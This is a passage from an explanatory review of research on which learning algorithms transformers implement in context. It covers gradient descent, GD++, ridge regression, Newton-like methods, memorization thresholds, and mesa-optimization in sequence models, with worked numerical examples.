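The bracket is the negative gradient at zero coefficients, and $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the preconditioner. Setting $\Lambda=I$ gives $\Gamma^{-1} = \frac{N}{N+d+1}I$ again, so two different proofs give the same step. With very long contexts, $\Gamma^{-1}$ approaches $\Lambda^{-1}$, the ideal preconditioner for unlimited examples. With shorter contexts, the steps are smaller, especially in directions where the inputs vary little. For two dimensions with variances 1 and 0.25 and ten pairs, the ideal multipliers are 1 and 4, but the network learns about 0.82 and 2.5.

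The assumption about the starting weights matters because a network that starts in that pattern already computes a preconditioned gradient step, though a tiny one with an arbitrary preconditioner. The theorem shows that training finds the right preconditioner, but not that a network with random values in every entry will drive the unwanted ones to zero. The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues provide evidence on that point, since they started from small random weights throughout and trained with Adam, a common practical variant of gradient descent.

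#### What the learned step cannot do

Because training fixes the preconditioner, a trained layer cannot fully use a longer context. Suppose a network trained on ten pairs in ten dimensions receives a million pairs from a new problem. $S$ is almost exactly the identity, and the best step size would be 1, but the network still uses 10/21. It predicts slightly less than half the correct value, so about 27% of the squared error remains. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for a test context of length $M$, the excess error shrinks at a rate of $1/M + 1/N^2$, where the part that depends on the training length $N$ remains however large $M$ becomes.

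They also worked out which changes in the data the layer can handle. Noisy labels and teachers unlike those in training do little harm in long contexts. Even if the labels are a nonlinear function of the inputs, the layer comes close to the best linear predictor, provided that the inputs follow the training distribution. Changing the input distribution does more harm, because the prediction is correct only if $\Gamma^{-1}$ roughly cancels $S$, and a layer trained with one covariance cannot cancel another. Doubling the inputs quadruples $S$, and therefore the implicit coefficient vector. Von Oswald and colleagues saw this failure when they widened the input range.

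Zhang and colleagues also considered prompts whose input covariance changes from one prompt to the next. They proved that a single linear layer trained on such prompts still reaches a global minimum but still fails under mild shifts in the inputs, because one fixed matrix cannot suit every covariance. In their experiments, larger nonlinear transformers handled these shifts better, particularly after training on varied covariances.

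### Two layers and more

If each layer carried out one plain gradient step, a two-layer network would match two steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues first tested a looped network, which applies the same layer twice. It outperformed two steps of gradient descent with a tuned learning rate, and its implicit weights moved away from those of plain gradient descent during training. The network did match GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer and has one extra parameter, $\gamma$.

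Trained networks with five separate layers came close to zero loss and again did better than plain gradient descent. GD++ matched them almost perfectly once each layer had its own learning rate and $\gamma$, ten parameters in all.

| Network | Closest algorithm | Numbers tuned | Does averaging the weights preserve the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | One gradient step | 1 | Yes |
| Two layers, shared weights | Two steps of GD++ | 2 | Yes |
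| Five layers, separate weights | Five steps of GD++ | 10 | Only for some seeds |

#### Is GD++ a real finding or a good fit?

The researchers introduced GD++, which has adjustable parameters, because plain gradient descent didn't fit the trained networks. With enough freedom to choose the algorithm and its parameters, someone could devise a "variant of gradient descent" to match almost any network that solves regression problems.

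The ten parameters of GD++ are less of a concern than they may seem. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the learning rates and $\gamma$ on the regression loss, as they did the networks, so the agreement does not come from fitting GD++ to the networks' outputs. The parameters are also the same for every context, so they cannot adjust a prediction to a particular set of examples. The last layer's $\gamma$ has no effect, because it changes inputs that no later layer uses. For the same reason, a one-layer network gains nothing from GD++, so the transformation appears only in networks with two or more layers.

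In looped networks, the weights contain the transformation. In a looped three-layer network, the product $PW_V$ had equal values along its diagonal except for the last entry, which acts as the learning rate. The construction for GD++ requires this pattern, while plain gradient descent would have zeros in place of the equal values. Von Oswald and colleagues separately calculated which $\gamma$ would best even out the curvature across their tasks, and the trained networks' values were only slightly smaller. With 25 pairs in context, the networks' $\gamma$ was 0.099. Condition numbers cluster close to 1 near that value and rise sharply above 0.1.

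The evidence that five-layer networks learn GD++ is weaker. Any method with almost no error has implicit weights close to the teacher's, so a high cosine similarity is less informative than for one layer. Behaviour on rescaled data is a better guide because accurate methods can fail in different ways there. GD++ and the five-layer networks degraded similarly on rescaled inputs and teachers. On normal, exponential or Laplace-distributed inputs, the looped networks still matched GD++ almost exactly, but the five-layer networks diverged from it far outside the training range.

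Some of the agreement on extreme inputs may be an artifact of clipping. To keep training stable in networks with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues clipped every token entry to between −10 and 10 after each layer, and they applied the same clipping to gradient descent. Both losses therefore level off at large inputs, even if the two algorithms would have behaved differently without clipping.

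Weight averaging settled the question for one-layer networks but mostly failed for five-layer networks. The failure is more a lack of evidence for GD++ than evidence against it. When layers have separate weights, a change of scale in one can be offset in another, so different sets of weights can be equivalent. The researchers had no correction for all of these equivalent sets and left a better one to future work. A different algorithm with similar accuracy might still fit the five-layer networks equally well.

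They found similar agreement in larger models. A looped network with ten layers matched GD++ and passed the averaging test, but it had a higher loss than a network with five separate layers, so being able to use a different rate and $\gamma$ at each layer helps considerably. A twelve-layer network with four heads per layer and feed-forward networks also resembled GD++, but they only hypothesize that it implements the algorithm.

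#### What theory predicts for deeper networks

The theorems for several layers mostly cover a restricted network whose layers update the labels but not the inputs, and they do not cover GD++. For layers with separate weights, Ahn and colleagues showed that the gradient of the training loss comes arbitrarily close to zero when every preconditioner is a multiple of the inverse input covariance. This does not prove that such weights minimize the loss, because the gradient can also vanish at points that are not minima. Ott notes that Ahn and colleagues also found weights close to this form in numerical experiments.

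Ott studied a looped network that applies one layer twice to two-dimensional, normally distributed inputs. With fewer than 15 examples, the best preconditioner is a multiple of the identity, so the network takes ordinary gradient steps. With 15 or more, the best preconditioner also rotates the gradient.

A small example shows how a rotation could help. With the earlier curvatures of 1 and 0.25, two steps at the best single learning rate leave 36% of the error in each direction. Two different rates, 1 and then 4, would remove the error completely, but a looped network has to use the same step twice. It can reach zero error with the preconditioner

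$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 1.2\\ -1.2 & 1.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

An initial error of $(1,1)$ becomes $(-0.9,\ 1.8)$ after the first step and $(0,0)$ after the second. The context loss rises from 0.625 to 0.81 before it falls to zero. In practice, a single matrix has to work for contexts with many different curvatures, so the optimum in Ott's theorem is a compromise that does not solve each one exactly.

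The looped networks trained on ten pairs probably don't use this rotation. Ott fitted a formula to numerical results for other sizes, and for two layers in ten dimensions it gives a threshold of about 76 examples. The networks trained on ten pairs could also transform their inputs, which gives them another way to handle uneven curvature. But the result shows that the best looped network need not take ordinary gradient steps, even when its layers can only update the labels.

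Changing the architecture can change which algorithm a network learns. Hagiwara trained a network with linear attention and layer normalization to fit straight lines, using the least-squares prediction as the target and a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. After allowing for equivalent sets of weights, the trained network used the closed-form construction described earlier. The networks of von Oswald and colleagues that matched gradient descent and GD++ had no normalization to perform the division, so they could only approach the least-squares answer over several layers.

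## Which algorithm do full transformers learn for linear regression?

A full transformer has softmax attention, feed-forward layers and normalization, so it can compute many functions that a linear layer cannot. Akyürek and colleagues trained such networks on noiseless problems in eight dimensions and looked for the textbook method whose predictions were closest to the networks' own. They searched over depth, width and number of heads. The network with the lowest validation loss had 16 layers and 4 heads, and represented each token with 512 numbers.

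### Which textbook method makes the same predictions?

Akyürek and colleagues compared methods by the average squared difference between two methods' predictions on the same context and query, and by the squared distance between the methods' implicit weights. For a method whose prediction is not linear in the query, the second measure uses the closest linear approximation.

The candidates were least squares, ridge regression, one gradient step on the whole context, one pass of gradient descent over the pairs one at a time, and two rules that average the labels of the three nearest inputs. Least squares fitted best by a wide margin, with both measures below 0.01 per dimension for almost every context length.

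Contexts with fewer than eight pairs are the most informative about the algorithm, because they don't determine the coefficients. The conventional least-squares solution is then the shortest coefficient vector that fits, and the network's predictions agreed with it. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data, in which the coefficients were drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Zero is therefore the best guess in any direction that the context doesn't cover.

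They tested this explanation by adding noise to the labels. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the coefficients have variance $\tau^2$, the predictor with the lowest expected error is ridge regression with the penalty

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

At every combination of variances tested, the ridge penalty that best matched the network was the Bayes-optimal one. Ridge regression with that penalty makes the best use of the context given the distribution of problems.

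Other procedures could make the same predictions. Gradient descent from zero also ends at the shortest weight vector that fits the context, because each step is a linear combination of the context inputs. The comparison included only one gradient step and one pass through the context examples, so it doesn't rule out a longer run of gradient descent.

#### Smaller networks

On noiseless contexts with too few pairs to determine the coefficients, the algorithm that best matched a network's predictions depended on the network's depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and networks with eight or more layers were closest to least squares. The gradient step was the best candidate for one-layer networks, but the match was still poor.

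The result for two to four layers is also ambiguous, because a few steps of gradient descent can shrink the coefficients by nearly the same amounts as ridge regression with a suitable penalty. Without multi-step gradient descent among the candidate algorithms, a network that used it could appear closest to ridge regression.

Width had a similar effect. Predictions came close to those of ridge regression once tokens had 16 numbers for eight-dimensional problems, or 32 for sixteen-dimensional ones. The closed-form construction described earlier stores a whole inverse matrix in a token, which would take 64 and 256 numbers respectively, so the trained networks must use a method that needs fewer numbers per token.

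### What softmax does to a gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single softmax layers, and their results help explain why the gradient step fitted one-layer networks poorly. A layer with one softmax head had a higher loss than a gradient step and implicit weights that pointed in a noticeably different direction. Changing the learning rate and the size of the starting weights made no significant difference.

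They explain the gap with an approximation. For small scores $s_i$, the exponential $e^{s_i}$ is about $1+s_i$, so the softmax gives the $i$-th pair a weight of roughly $(1+s_i-\bar s)/N$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. The head's output is then

$$\bar y + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (s_i-\bar s)\,y_i .$$

A gradient step has no term corresponding to the average label $\bar y$. A second head can subtract this term, and the trained weights showed such a correction. In layers with two heads, the off-diagonal entries of the two key–query products had opposite signs and almost cancelled, so their sum was nearly diagonal, as the gradient-descent construction requires.

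Two heads reduced the gap considerably but didn't close it. Von Oswald and colleagues assume in their derivation that the layer's other matrices can absorb the softmax's division by its total, but that division also subtracts $\bar s$ from every score. In the earlier example with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and labels 2 and −1, the query $(1,1)$ has the same score with both inputs, so one softmax head returns the average label, 0.5. This matches the gradient step's prediction, but for the query $(2,2)$ the gradient step predicts 1 and the head still returns 0.5. Subtracting a second head with reversed scores gives 0 for both queries, because the two heads return the same value.

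With two heads, softmax layers match a gradient step closely enough to suggest that they approximate one, but the evidence is weaker than for linear layers. Unlike linear layers, the softmax layers never reached a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 with the gradient step, so they were computing something at least slightly different.

Layer normalization, which rescales each token to a standard size, also weakened the match, and adding heads didn't help much. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute the weaker match to rescaling, which removes information about how large a token's input and label were. They speculate that such losses become negligible in deep, wide transformers.

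The division in softmax does not prevent transformers from implementing gradient descent on some other losses. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, construct softmax layers that take exact, normalized gradient steps on a classification loss.

### What probes find inside the network

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside a network trained on four-dimensional problems. They froze its weights and trained probes to read the moment vector $X^\top y$ and the least-squares coefficients from its activations. The moment vector is the negative gradient at zero coefficients and also appears in the formula for ridge regression.

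Probes could read the moment vector from about layer 7 and the coefficients from about layer 12. We would expect this order if the transformer computed the coefficients from the moments. Small neural-network probes did better than linear ones, so the transformer encodes both quantities nonlinearly, whereas the constructions store them as plain numbers.

As one would expect, probes found the values for the first $n$ pairs mainly at the token of the $n$-th label. After four pairs, which determine the coefficients exactly, the probes drew on all later label tokens about equally.

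A probe can sometimes succeed by doing the calculation itself. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a network on problems whose coefficients were always 1, so that it could predict labels without learning anything from the context. Probes recovered the moments much less accurately from this network. The control is less useful for the coefficients because, with four or more pairs, the least-squares answer is a vector of ones in every prompt, and a probe could learn to output it without reading the activations.

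Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the probed quantity to make its prediction. A stronger test would change the encoded coefficients and check whether the prediction changed to match. Finding the two quantities also doesn't by itself distinguish among gradient descent, ridge regression and faster iterative methods, because all of them use $X^\top y$ and can arrive at the least-squares coefficients.

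### Do deep networks use a second-order method?

Gradient descent and faster methods approach the answer at different rates, so one way to distinguish them is to follow the predictions from layer to layer. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, using a 12-layer softmax transformer trained on noiseless problems in 20 dimensions with up to 40 pairs. At each layer they retrained only the final linear readout to get the best prediction available at that depth.

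They compared these predictions with gradient descent and with the iterative Newton method, which gradually improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y .$$

If $S$ is a single number $s$, the relative error of the estimate is $1 - sM_k$, and each iteration squares it. An error of 0.9 becomes 0.81, then 0.66, then 0.43, and after seven iterations it is about one in a million. Gradient descent multiplies the error by a fixed factor, so with a factor of 0.9 it would need 128 steps to reach the same error.

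Fu and colleagues matched each layer to the number of iterations that gave the most similar errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations, and the last few layers essentially computed least squares. The number of gradient steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

The exponential growth follows largely from the formulas. After $k$ iterations, Newton's method reaches exactly the same coefficients as $2^k$ steps of gradient descent with a suitable preconditioner. At three iterations per layer, each layer therefore multiplies the equivalent number of gradient descent steps by eight. Both methods approach the same least-squares solution, but at different speeds.

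#### Unevenly spread inputs

Fu and colleagues also trained networks on inputs with a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, rotating these directions at random for each prompt. Gradient descent, which is slow on such uneven inputs, needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for evenly spread inputs.

The directions changed with every prompt, so the network must have used the curvature of each context. That rules out both 12 plain gradient steps and 12 steps with fixed preconditioners.

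#### How far the evidence goes

Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. The evidence doesn't single out Newton's method, because BFGS, another fast method that gradually builds an estimate of the curvature, also matched the layers at a steady rate.

They also proved that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers, but the trained network can't be using that construction. It would need 29 layers for 21 iterations, and the network has 12. The proof also uses a different attention function from the trained network's and lets tokens attend to later ones. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a related construction that needs two layers of linear attention for one Newton step of matrix inversion. Adding feed-forward layers extends it to second-order methods for logistic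 regression. Both results concern what transformers can compute and don't establish which algorithm they learn in training.

The results of Fu and colleagues only partly conflict with the gradient-descent account. GD++, the gradient-descent variant that matched multi-layer linear networks, converges at the same rate as Newton's method. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* offers this as a plausible explanation for those results. Both methods adjust for the curvature of the loss in the current context. Layer-by-layer predictions can show that a network makes this adjustment, but several procedures could produce it.

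The architecture also affects which method training finds. Fu and colleagues trained LSTMs, a type of network that reads its input one item at a time, on the same problems. The LSTMs made larger errors than the transformers and favoured recent examples, as gradient descent does when it processes the pairs one by one. Their predictions didn't improve from layer to layer.

### Adapting to unknown noise

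In the noise experiments of Akyürek and colleagues, one penalty was optimal for a whole training distribution. The problem is harder if the noise varies between prompts, because the network has to estimate from the context how much to shrink the coefficients. One possibility is that it contains several algorithms and selects among them. Bai and colleagues (2023) are a standard reference for this account. Zhang and Cao cite them for constructing transformers that run ridge regression, the lasso (which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients) and other methods. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* lists the work of Bai and colleagues among results on how transformers can implement model selection.

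That paper also reports that networks with linear attention learned a different solution when each training prompt had its own noise level, which the network did not receive. The trained networks did better than GD++, which behaved as though the noise were the same in every prompt, and matched or beat many baselines, including several based on ridge regression.

Part of the learned method is a simple rescaling. With $n$ evenly spread examples and standard normal coefficients, the ideal ridge solution is roughly the least-squares solution multiplied by

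$$\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}.$$

For 20 examples, this factor is 1 without noise and 0.8 with a noise variance of 5. A layer can imitate it by multiplying every label entry by $1+\omega\sum_i y_i^2$, where $\omega$ is a negative number fixed by training. Noise makes the labels larger, so noisier prompts get more shrinkage. This one formula adjusts continuously to the context, so the network doesn't need to switch between separate algorithms.

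The learned updates also contain a term that resembles momentum, in which earlier gradients influence later steps. Networks restricted to diagonal weight matrices, with four numbers per head, performed about as well as unrestricted ones. These experiments used linear attention, so they show that adaptation to noise doesn't require softmax or feed-forward layers. A full transformer might adapt differently.

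### Memorized tasks

The networks described so far were trained on prompts that each had new coefficients. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew a fixed set of $M$ coefficient vectors and reused them throughout training, with new inputs and noise each time. The problems had eight dimensions, up to 16 pairs and a noise variance of 0.25. The main network had eight softmax layers.

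Ridge regression is not the best predictor for this training set. A network that has memorized the $M$ vectors only needs to work out which of them produced the context. The optimal prediction uses a weighted average of the stored vectors:

$$\hat w = \sum_{m=1}^M p_m\,w^{(m)}, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{L_{\text{in}}(w^{(m)})}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The context loss appears here too, but the method uses it to score stored candidates and never follows its gradient.

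The two methods give different answers on new problems. Suppose a network has memorized the slopes 1 and 3 and receives ten copies of the pair (1, 2.5). With a noise variance of 0.25, the formula puts almost all the weight on the nearer slope and gives 3, while ridge regression gives 2.44.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's predictions followed the stored-task formula. It did very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks rose, its predictions moved gradually towards ridge regression.

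Raventós and colleagues found a threshold in the number of training tasks by training on more prompts without adding tasks. Extra training moved the network towards the stored-task formula below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a network with half the layers and half the width.

Above the threshold, the network does not fully minimize its outer objective. The stored-task formula still has a lower training loss than ridge regression, yet the network moves further from that formula with more training. Someone who knew only the training loss and the training data would therefore expect the wrong algorithm.

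#### Limited memory and short training

A simple loss of precision in storing so many vectors doesn't account for the transformer's predictions. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by blurring the stored-task formula, replacing each vector with a cloud of nearby ones. They chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better than the blurred formula.

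Short training doesn't seem to be the cause either, because training the smaller network four times as long did not move the threshold. Below the threshold, the smaller network's predictions first approached those of ridge regression and later moved away from them. A network can therefore use a general method for part of its training and then replace it with memorization.

The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ in 32. Making the smaller network deeper or wider also raised it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

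Whether transformers learn ridge regression depends on how the experimenter draws the tasks. When Raventós and colleagues drew coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which produces more values near zero and more extreme values than a Gaussian, networks above the threshold approached the best predictor for that distribution. That predictor's penalty is not the squared size of the coefficients.

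### Competing circuits

Raventós and colleagues compared predictions but did not trace how the networks computed them. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the computation in two-layer softmax transformers for a related problem, predicting the next symbol in a Markov chain. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The training set contained a fixed number of chains over ten symbols.

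Their networks could also either memorize or generalize. A network that memorized identified which training chain had produced the sequence and used that chain's stored probabilities, while one that generalized estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself. Each approach could use either the frequency of single symbols alone or pairs of neighbouring symbols, which made four strategies.

Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each algorithm by removing connections one at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the circuit that generalizes from pairs, the first layer copies each symbol into the next symbol's token. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages the symbols that followed them. In the circuit that memorizes from pairs, the second layer averages information about all the pairs into one vector that identifies the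 chain, and a feed-forward layer combines this vector with the current symbol to make the prediction.

They also took the identifying vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it into the network's activations while it processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain. This shows that the network uses the vector, whereas the regression probes could not show that it uses the moments or coefficients.

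The number of chains determined which circuit won:

- Below about 94 chains, the networks went on to memorize without first learning to generalize from pairs.
- Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, they first generalized from pairs and would eventually memorize if trained for long enough.
- Above about 7,000 chains, they appeared to keep generalizing indefinitely.

The upper threshold is extrapolated from how long networks took to start memorizing. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower one to competition between circuits, in which the circuit that becomes useful first receives most of the further training. The lower threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the generalizing circuit, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorization by giving the network the chain's identity.

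A similar race could explain why regression networks below the threshold resemble ridge regression before they memorize, but testing this would require separate experiments. Gibson and colleagues also found that, in a simplified model, the memorizing type of circuit can generalize optimally under some architectures, so two different circuits could make the same predictions, even on new chains.

### Where the algorithm is known

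Adversarial contexts provide a stricter test than random ones because an attacker chooses the examples to cause errors. If two systems run the same algorithm, an attack on one should usually work on the other. Anwar and colleagues (2024) studied such attacks on in-context linear regression. According to Zhang and Cao's summary, the attacks transferred poorly between transformers and classical algorithms, and also between transformers trained from different random seeds.

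The second finding counts against treating a full transformer as interchangeable with least squares or ridge regression. Networks might still share an algorithm but approximate it with different small errors, which an attack could exploit. Akyürek and colleagues measured close agreement, but only as an average over ordinary random contexts.

The evidence about which regression algorithm transformers learn is strongest for small networks whose weights researchers have compared with a formula. For deep softmax networks, the evidence supports a description of their predictions on data similar to their training data, and partly constrains how the layers compute those predictions.

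| Network | Training data | Closest match | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear-attention layer | New coefficients in each prompt | One gradient step | Weights, predictions and proofs |
| Linear-attention layers with shared weights | New coefficients in each prompt | GD++ | Weights and predictions |
| One softmax layer with two heads | New coefficients in each prompt | Roughly one gradient step | Predictions and a partial match in the weights |
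| 12 softmax layers | New coefficients, no noise | Some second-order method | Predictions at each layer |
| 16 softmax layers | New coefficients, with or without noise | Least squares or Bayes-optimal ridge regression | Predictions |
| 8 softmax layers | Up to about 64 fixed coefficient vectors | Weighted average of stored vectors | Predictions |
| 8 softmax layers | More than about 32,000 fixed coefficient vectors | Ridge regression | Predictions |

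## Does the finding hold for sequences, nonlinear tasks and other losses?

Most of the networks described so far fitted linear functions, and the simplest ones received each input in the same token as its label. Researchers have relaxed both conditions in small networks trained from scratch on synthetic data. They still find gradient steps on a squared error in these networks, usually after an earlier layer has prepared the data. There is less evidence for other losses, and some of it consists of constructed weights that training may never produce.

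### Sine waves

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, the paper with the one-layer construction, also includes a nonlinear task. Each prompt contains points from a sine wave, and the amplitude and phase change from prompt to prompt. A linear attention layer can only predict along a straight line, so von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues put a feed-forward network in front of it. This network turns each input $x$ into a list of features $m(x)$, and the attention layer can then take a gradient step on

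$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\left(w^\top m(x_i) - y_i\right)^2 .$$

The prediction is nonlinear in $x$ but still linear in $w$, so the construction works as before with $m(x)$ in place of $x$.

The trained transformer had similar errors to an ordinary feed-forward network trained so that one gradient step on its output layer would fit a new wave. Their predicted curves also looked alike, both before and after the step. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for linear regression, which also included a comparison of the weights.

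The task is also closer to linear regression than it looks. Since

$$A\sin(x+\varphi) = (A\cos\varphi)\sin x + (A\sin\varphi)\cos x ,$$

two features, $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, turn every wave into a linear problem with two coefficients. The features are the same for every prompt, so the network can store them in its weights and leave only the coefficients to be learned from the context. The experiment extends the finding to functions that become linear after a fixed change of inputs. It gives no evidence that the inner procedure can learn new features.

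### Token binding

The same paper tested a two-layer attention network on prompts in which inputs and labels occupy separate tokens. A gradient step needs both in the same token, so the network has to combine them first. After training, its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two, and training took about ten times as long as for a single layer given inputs and labels already paired. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each input became highly sensitive to the next token, which holds the label. The first layer had apparently learned to copy each label into its input's token, which left only the second layer for the gradient step.

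This copying of neighbouring tokens into one position is called token binding. It also determines the inner loss, because later layers fit the pairs that the first layer binds.

### Predicting the next state of a system

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues dropped the division into inputs and labels. They trained networks on the successive states of simulated systems,

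$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \text{noise},$$

where $W^*$ is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the state without changing its length. Each sequence had its own $W^*$. The network had to predict the next state at every position, much as a language model predicts the next token.

The proposed inner loss treats every past transition as a training pair:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\left\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\right\|^2 .$$

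The implicit weights are now a matrix $\Phi$, the network's current estimate of $W^*$. If each token holds both the current and the previous state, one linear attention layer can take a gradient step on this loss. Starting from $\Phi = 0$ with step size $\eta$, it predicts

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \eta\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\left(s_{t'}^\top s_t\right).$$

Suppose $W^*$ is a quarter turn and the first three states are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$. The third state has a dot product of $-1$ with the first and 0 with the second. With $\eta = 1$, the layer predicts $-1$ times the state that followed the first, which is $(0,-1)$. This is correct, even though $(-1,0)$ has not appeared earlier in the sequence.

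Von Oswald and colleagues first gave single linear layers tokens that already contained both states. After training, the layers had the same loss as a tuned gradient step at every sequence length, and their weights closely resembled the construction. The gradient step matched the layers' outputs perfectly only when it started from a learned matrix instead of zero. The weights also had some faint extra structure, which the researchers attribute to a modified inner loss found by training. The single-layer match also held for systems whose states shrink over time.

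The result disappeared when every sequence shared the same $W^*$. A single trained layer did far better than a gradient step, its weights were harder to interpret, and the researchers found no sign of their proposed algorithms. The network could store $W^*$, as the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues stored a small set of coefficient vectors. Next-token training therefore produces an inner learner only if the sequences differ in some way that the network has to work out from the context.

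### Several layers

In regression, repeating the layer repeats the gradient step because the first layer reduces every label using the same coefficients. In a network that predicts at every position, attention is causal, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The first layer therefore uses different coefficients at each position, and repeating it doesn't repeat the gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues note that stacking the one-layer construction gives a biased algorithm, which they expect to be slower than ordinary gradient descent.

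They propose using the extra layers to improve the conditioning of the problem instead. Write

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'}s_{t'}^\top + \mu I ,$$

where $\mu$ is a ridge penalty. If the network could replace the current state $s_t$ with $A_t^{-1}s_t$, a single gradient step from zero would give the exact ridge regression prediction. Layers can approximate this product by repeating

$$x^{(k+1)} = s_t + (I - A_t)\,x^{(k)},\qquad x^{(0)} = s_t .$$

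If $A_t$ were 0.5, its inverse would be 2 and the successive estimates would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The iteration works only when the eigenvalues of $A_t$ lie between 0 and 2, so the data may need rescaling. Linear attention can compute $A_t x^{(k)}$ because the product is a sum of past states weighted by dot products. A faster version of the iteration has adjustable step sizes and a term that resembles momentum.

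#### Sixteen numbers per head

The researchers then trained a six-layer linear network with four heads per layer. The two weight products that describe each head contain 3,200 numbers, but most of these form blocks, each close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The researchers kept only the average of each block's diagonal, which reduced the description to 16 numbers per head. The compressed network had almost the same loss as the original, and so did a network with weights halfway between the two.

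Von Oswald and colleagues had a short formula for the computation but no clear account of the inner objective it was minimizing. They found the formula hard to interpret as an optimizer and could not connect it exactly to their multi-layer construction.

They instead trained one set of linear probes to read the next state $s_{t+1}$ from each layer's activations, and another to read an approximation of $A_t^{-1}s_t$. Both became more accurate in deeper layers and with longer contexts. Any network that refines its prediction from layer to layer would probably produce the first result, so the second is more informative. The second set of probes was also much less accurate on networks trained with a single shared $W^*$, which served as a control. As with the earlier regression probes, this doesn't show that the network uses the probed quantity.

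The predictions provide separate support. At each context length, the six-layer network's loss almost exactly matched the loss from six steps of the proposed algorithm. As in the earlier regression experiments, the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well rather than to imitate the network.

### Full transformers

A standard transformer receives one state per token, so it has to bind tokens itself. Von Oswald and colleagues trained seven-layer networks with softmax attention, feed-forward layers and normalization. From the first layer's output at position 50, a linear probe recovered state 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for earlier states. The first layer attended to the current and previous positions regardless of what the states contained.

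The networks bound more tokens when they needed them. In a second task, they saw only a low-dimensional projection of each state, so one observation no longer determined what came next. Suppose a point moves around a circle by an angle $\omega$ at each step and the network sees only its horizontal position $s_t$. Without noise, the next position is

$$s_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,s_t - s_{t-1},$$

so two observations make the problem linear again. In general, the number of observations times their dimension must be at least the dimension of the hidden state. In the trained networks, probes could recover the previous four observations from the first layer's output.

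A third task passed each state through a nonlinear function and multiplied the result by $W^*$. Early layers learned features from which a linear probe could read the function's output, much as the feed-forward network supplied features for the sine waves. Seven steps of the proposed algorithm, applied to the true features, predicted about as well as the seven-layer network. The algorithm was given features that the transformer had to learn, so similar losses don't establish that the two process those features in the same way.

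#### Replacing softmax layers

If the later layers carry out gradient-based regression, their softmax should have little effect. To test this on the fully visible linear systems, the researchers trained a linear attention layer to reproduce one softmax layer's recorded outputs, then replaced the softmax layer with it. When the states had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first barely changed the network's loss. A linear layer could not replace the first layer, as one would expect if the first layer copies individual tokens. The researchers replaced one layer at a time, so the test doesn't show whether the network would still work with all its later layers replaced.

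The result counts against a rival explanation based on induction heads, circuits that interpretability researchers have found in language models. An induction head binds neighbouring tokens and then copies what followed past tokens similar to the current one, as does the circuit that generalizes from pairs in the Markov-chain networks of Gibson and colleagues. Copying this way requires a sharp softmax. In the quarter-turn example, the past state most similar to $(-1,0)$ is $(0,1)$, which was followed by $(-1,0)$, so an induction head would wrongly predict $(-1,0)$ again. Similarity lookup also needs far more examples as the dimension grows. When von Oswald and colleagues increased the context length in proportion to the dimension, the predictions of similarity lookup still got worse, while those of regularized least squares changed little.

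### Regression prompts

The researchers also gave the seven-layer networks ordinary regression prompts, without further training. Each prompt alternated inputs and labels, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, with $y_i = W^*x_i$. The error rose at first but fell as the prompt grew longer, so the networks could use their sequence-learning procedure on a task they had not seen. However, the error never became as low as it should have.

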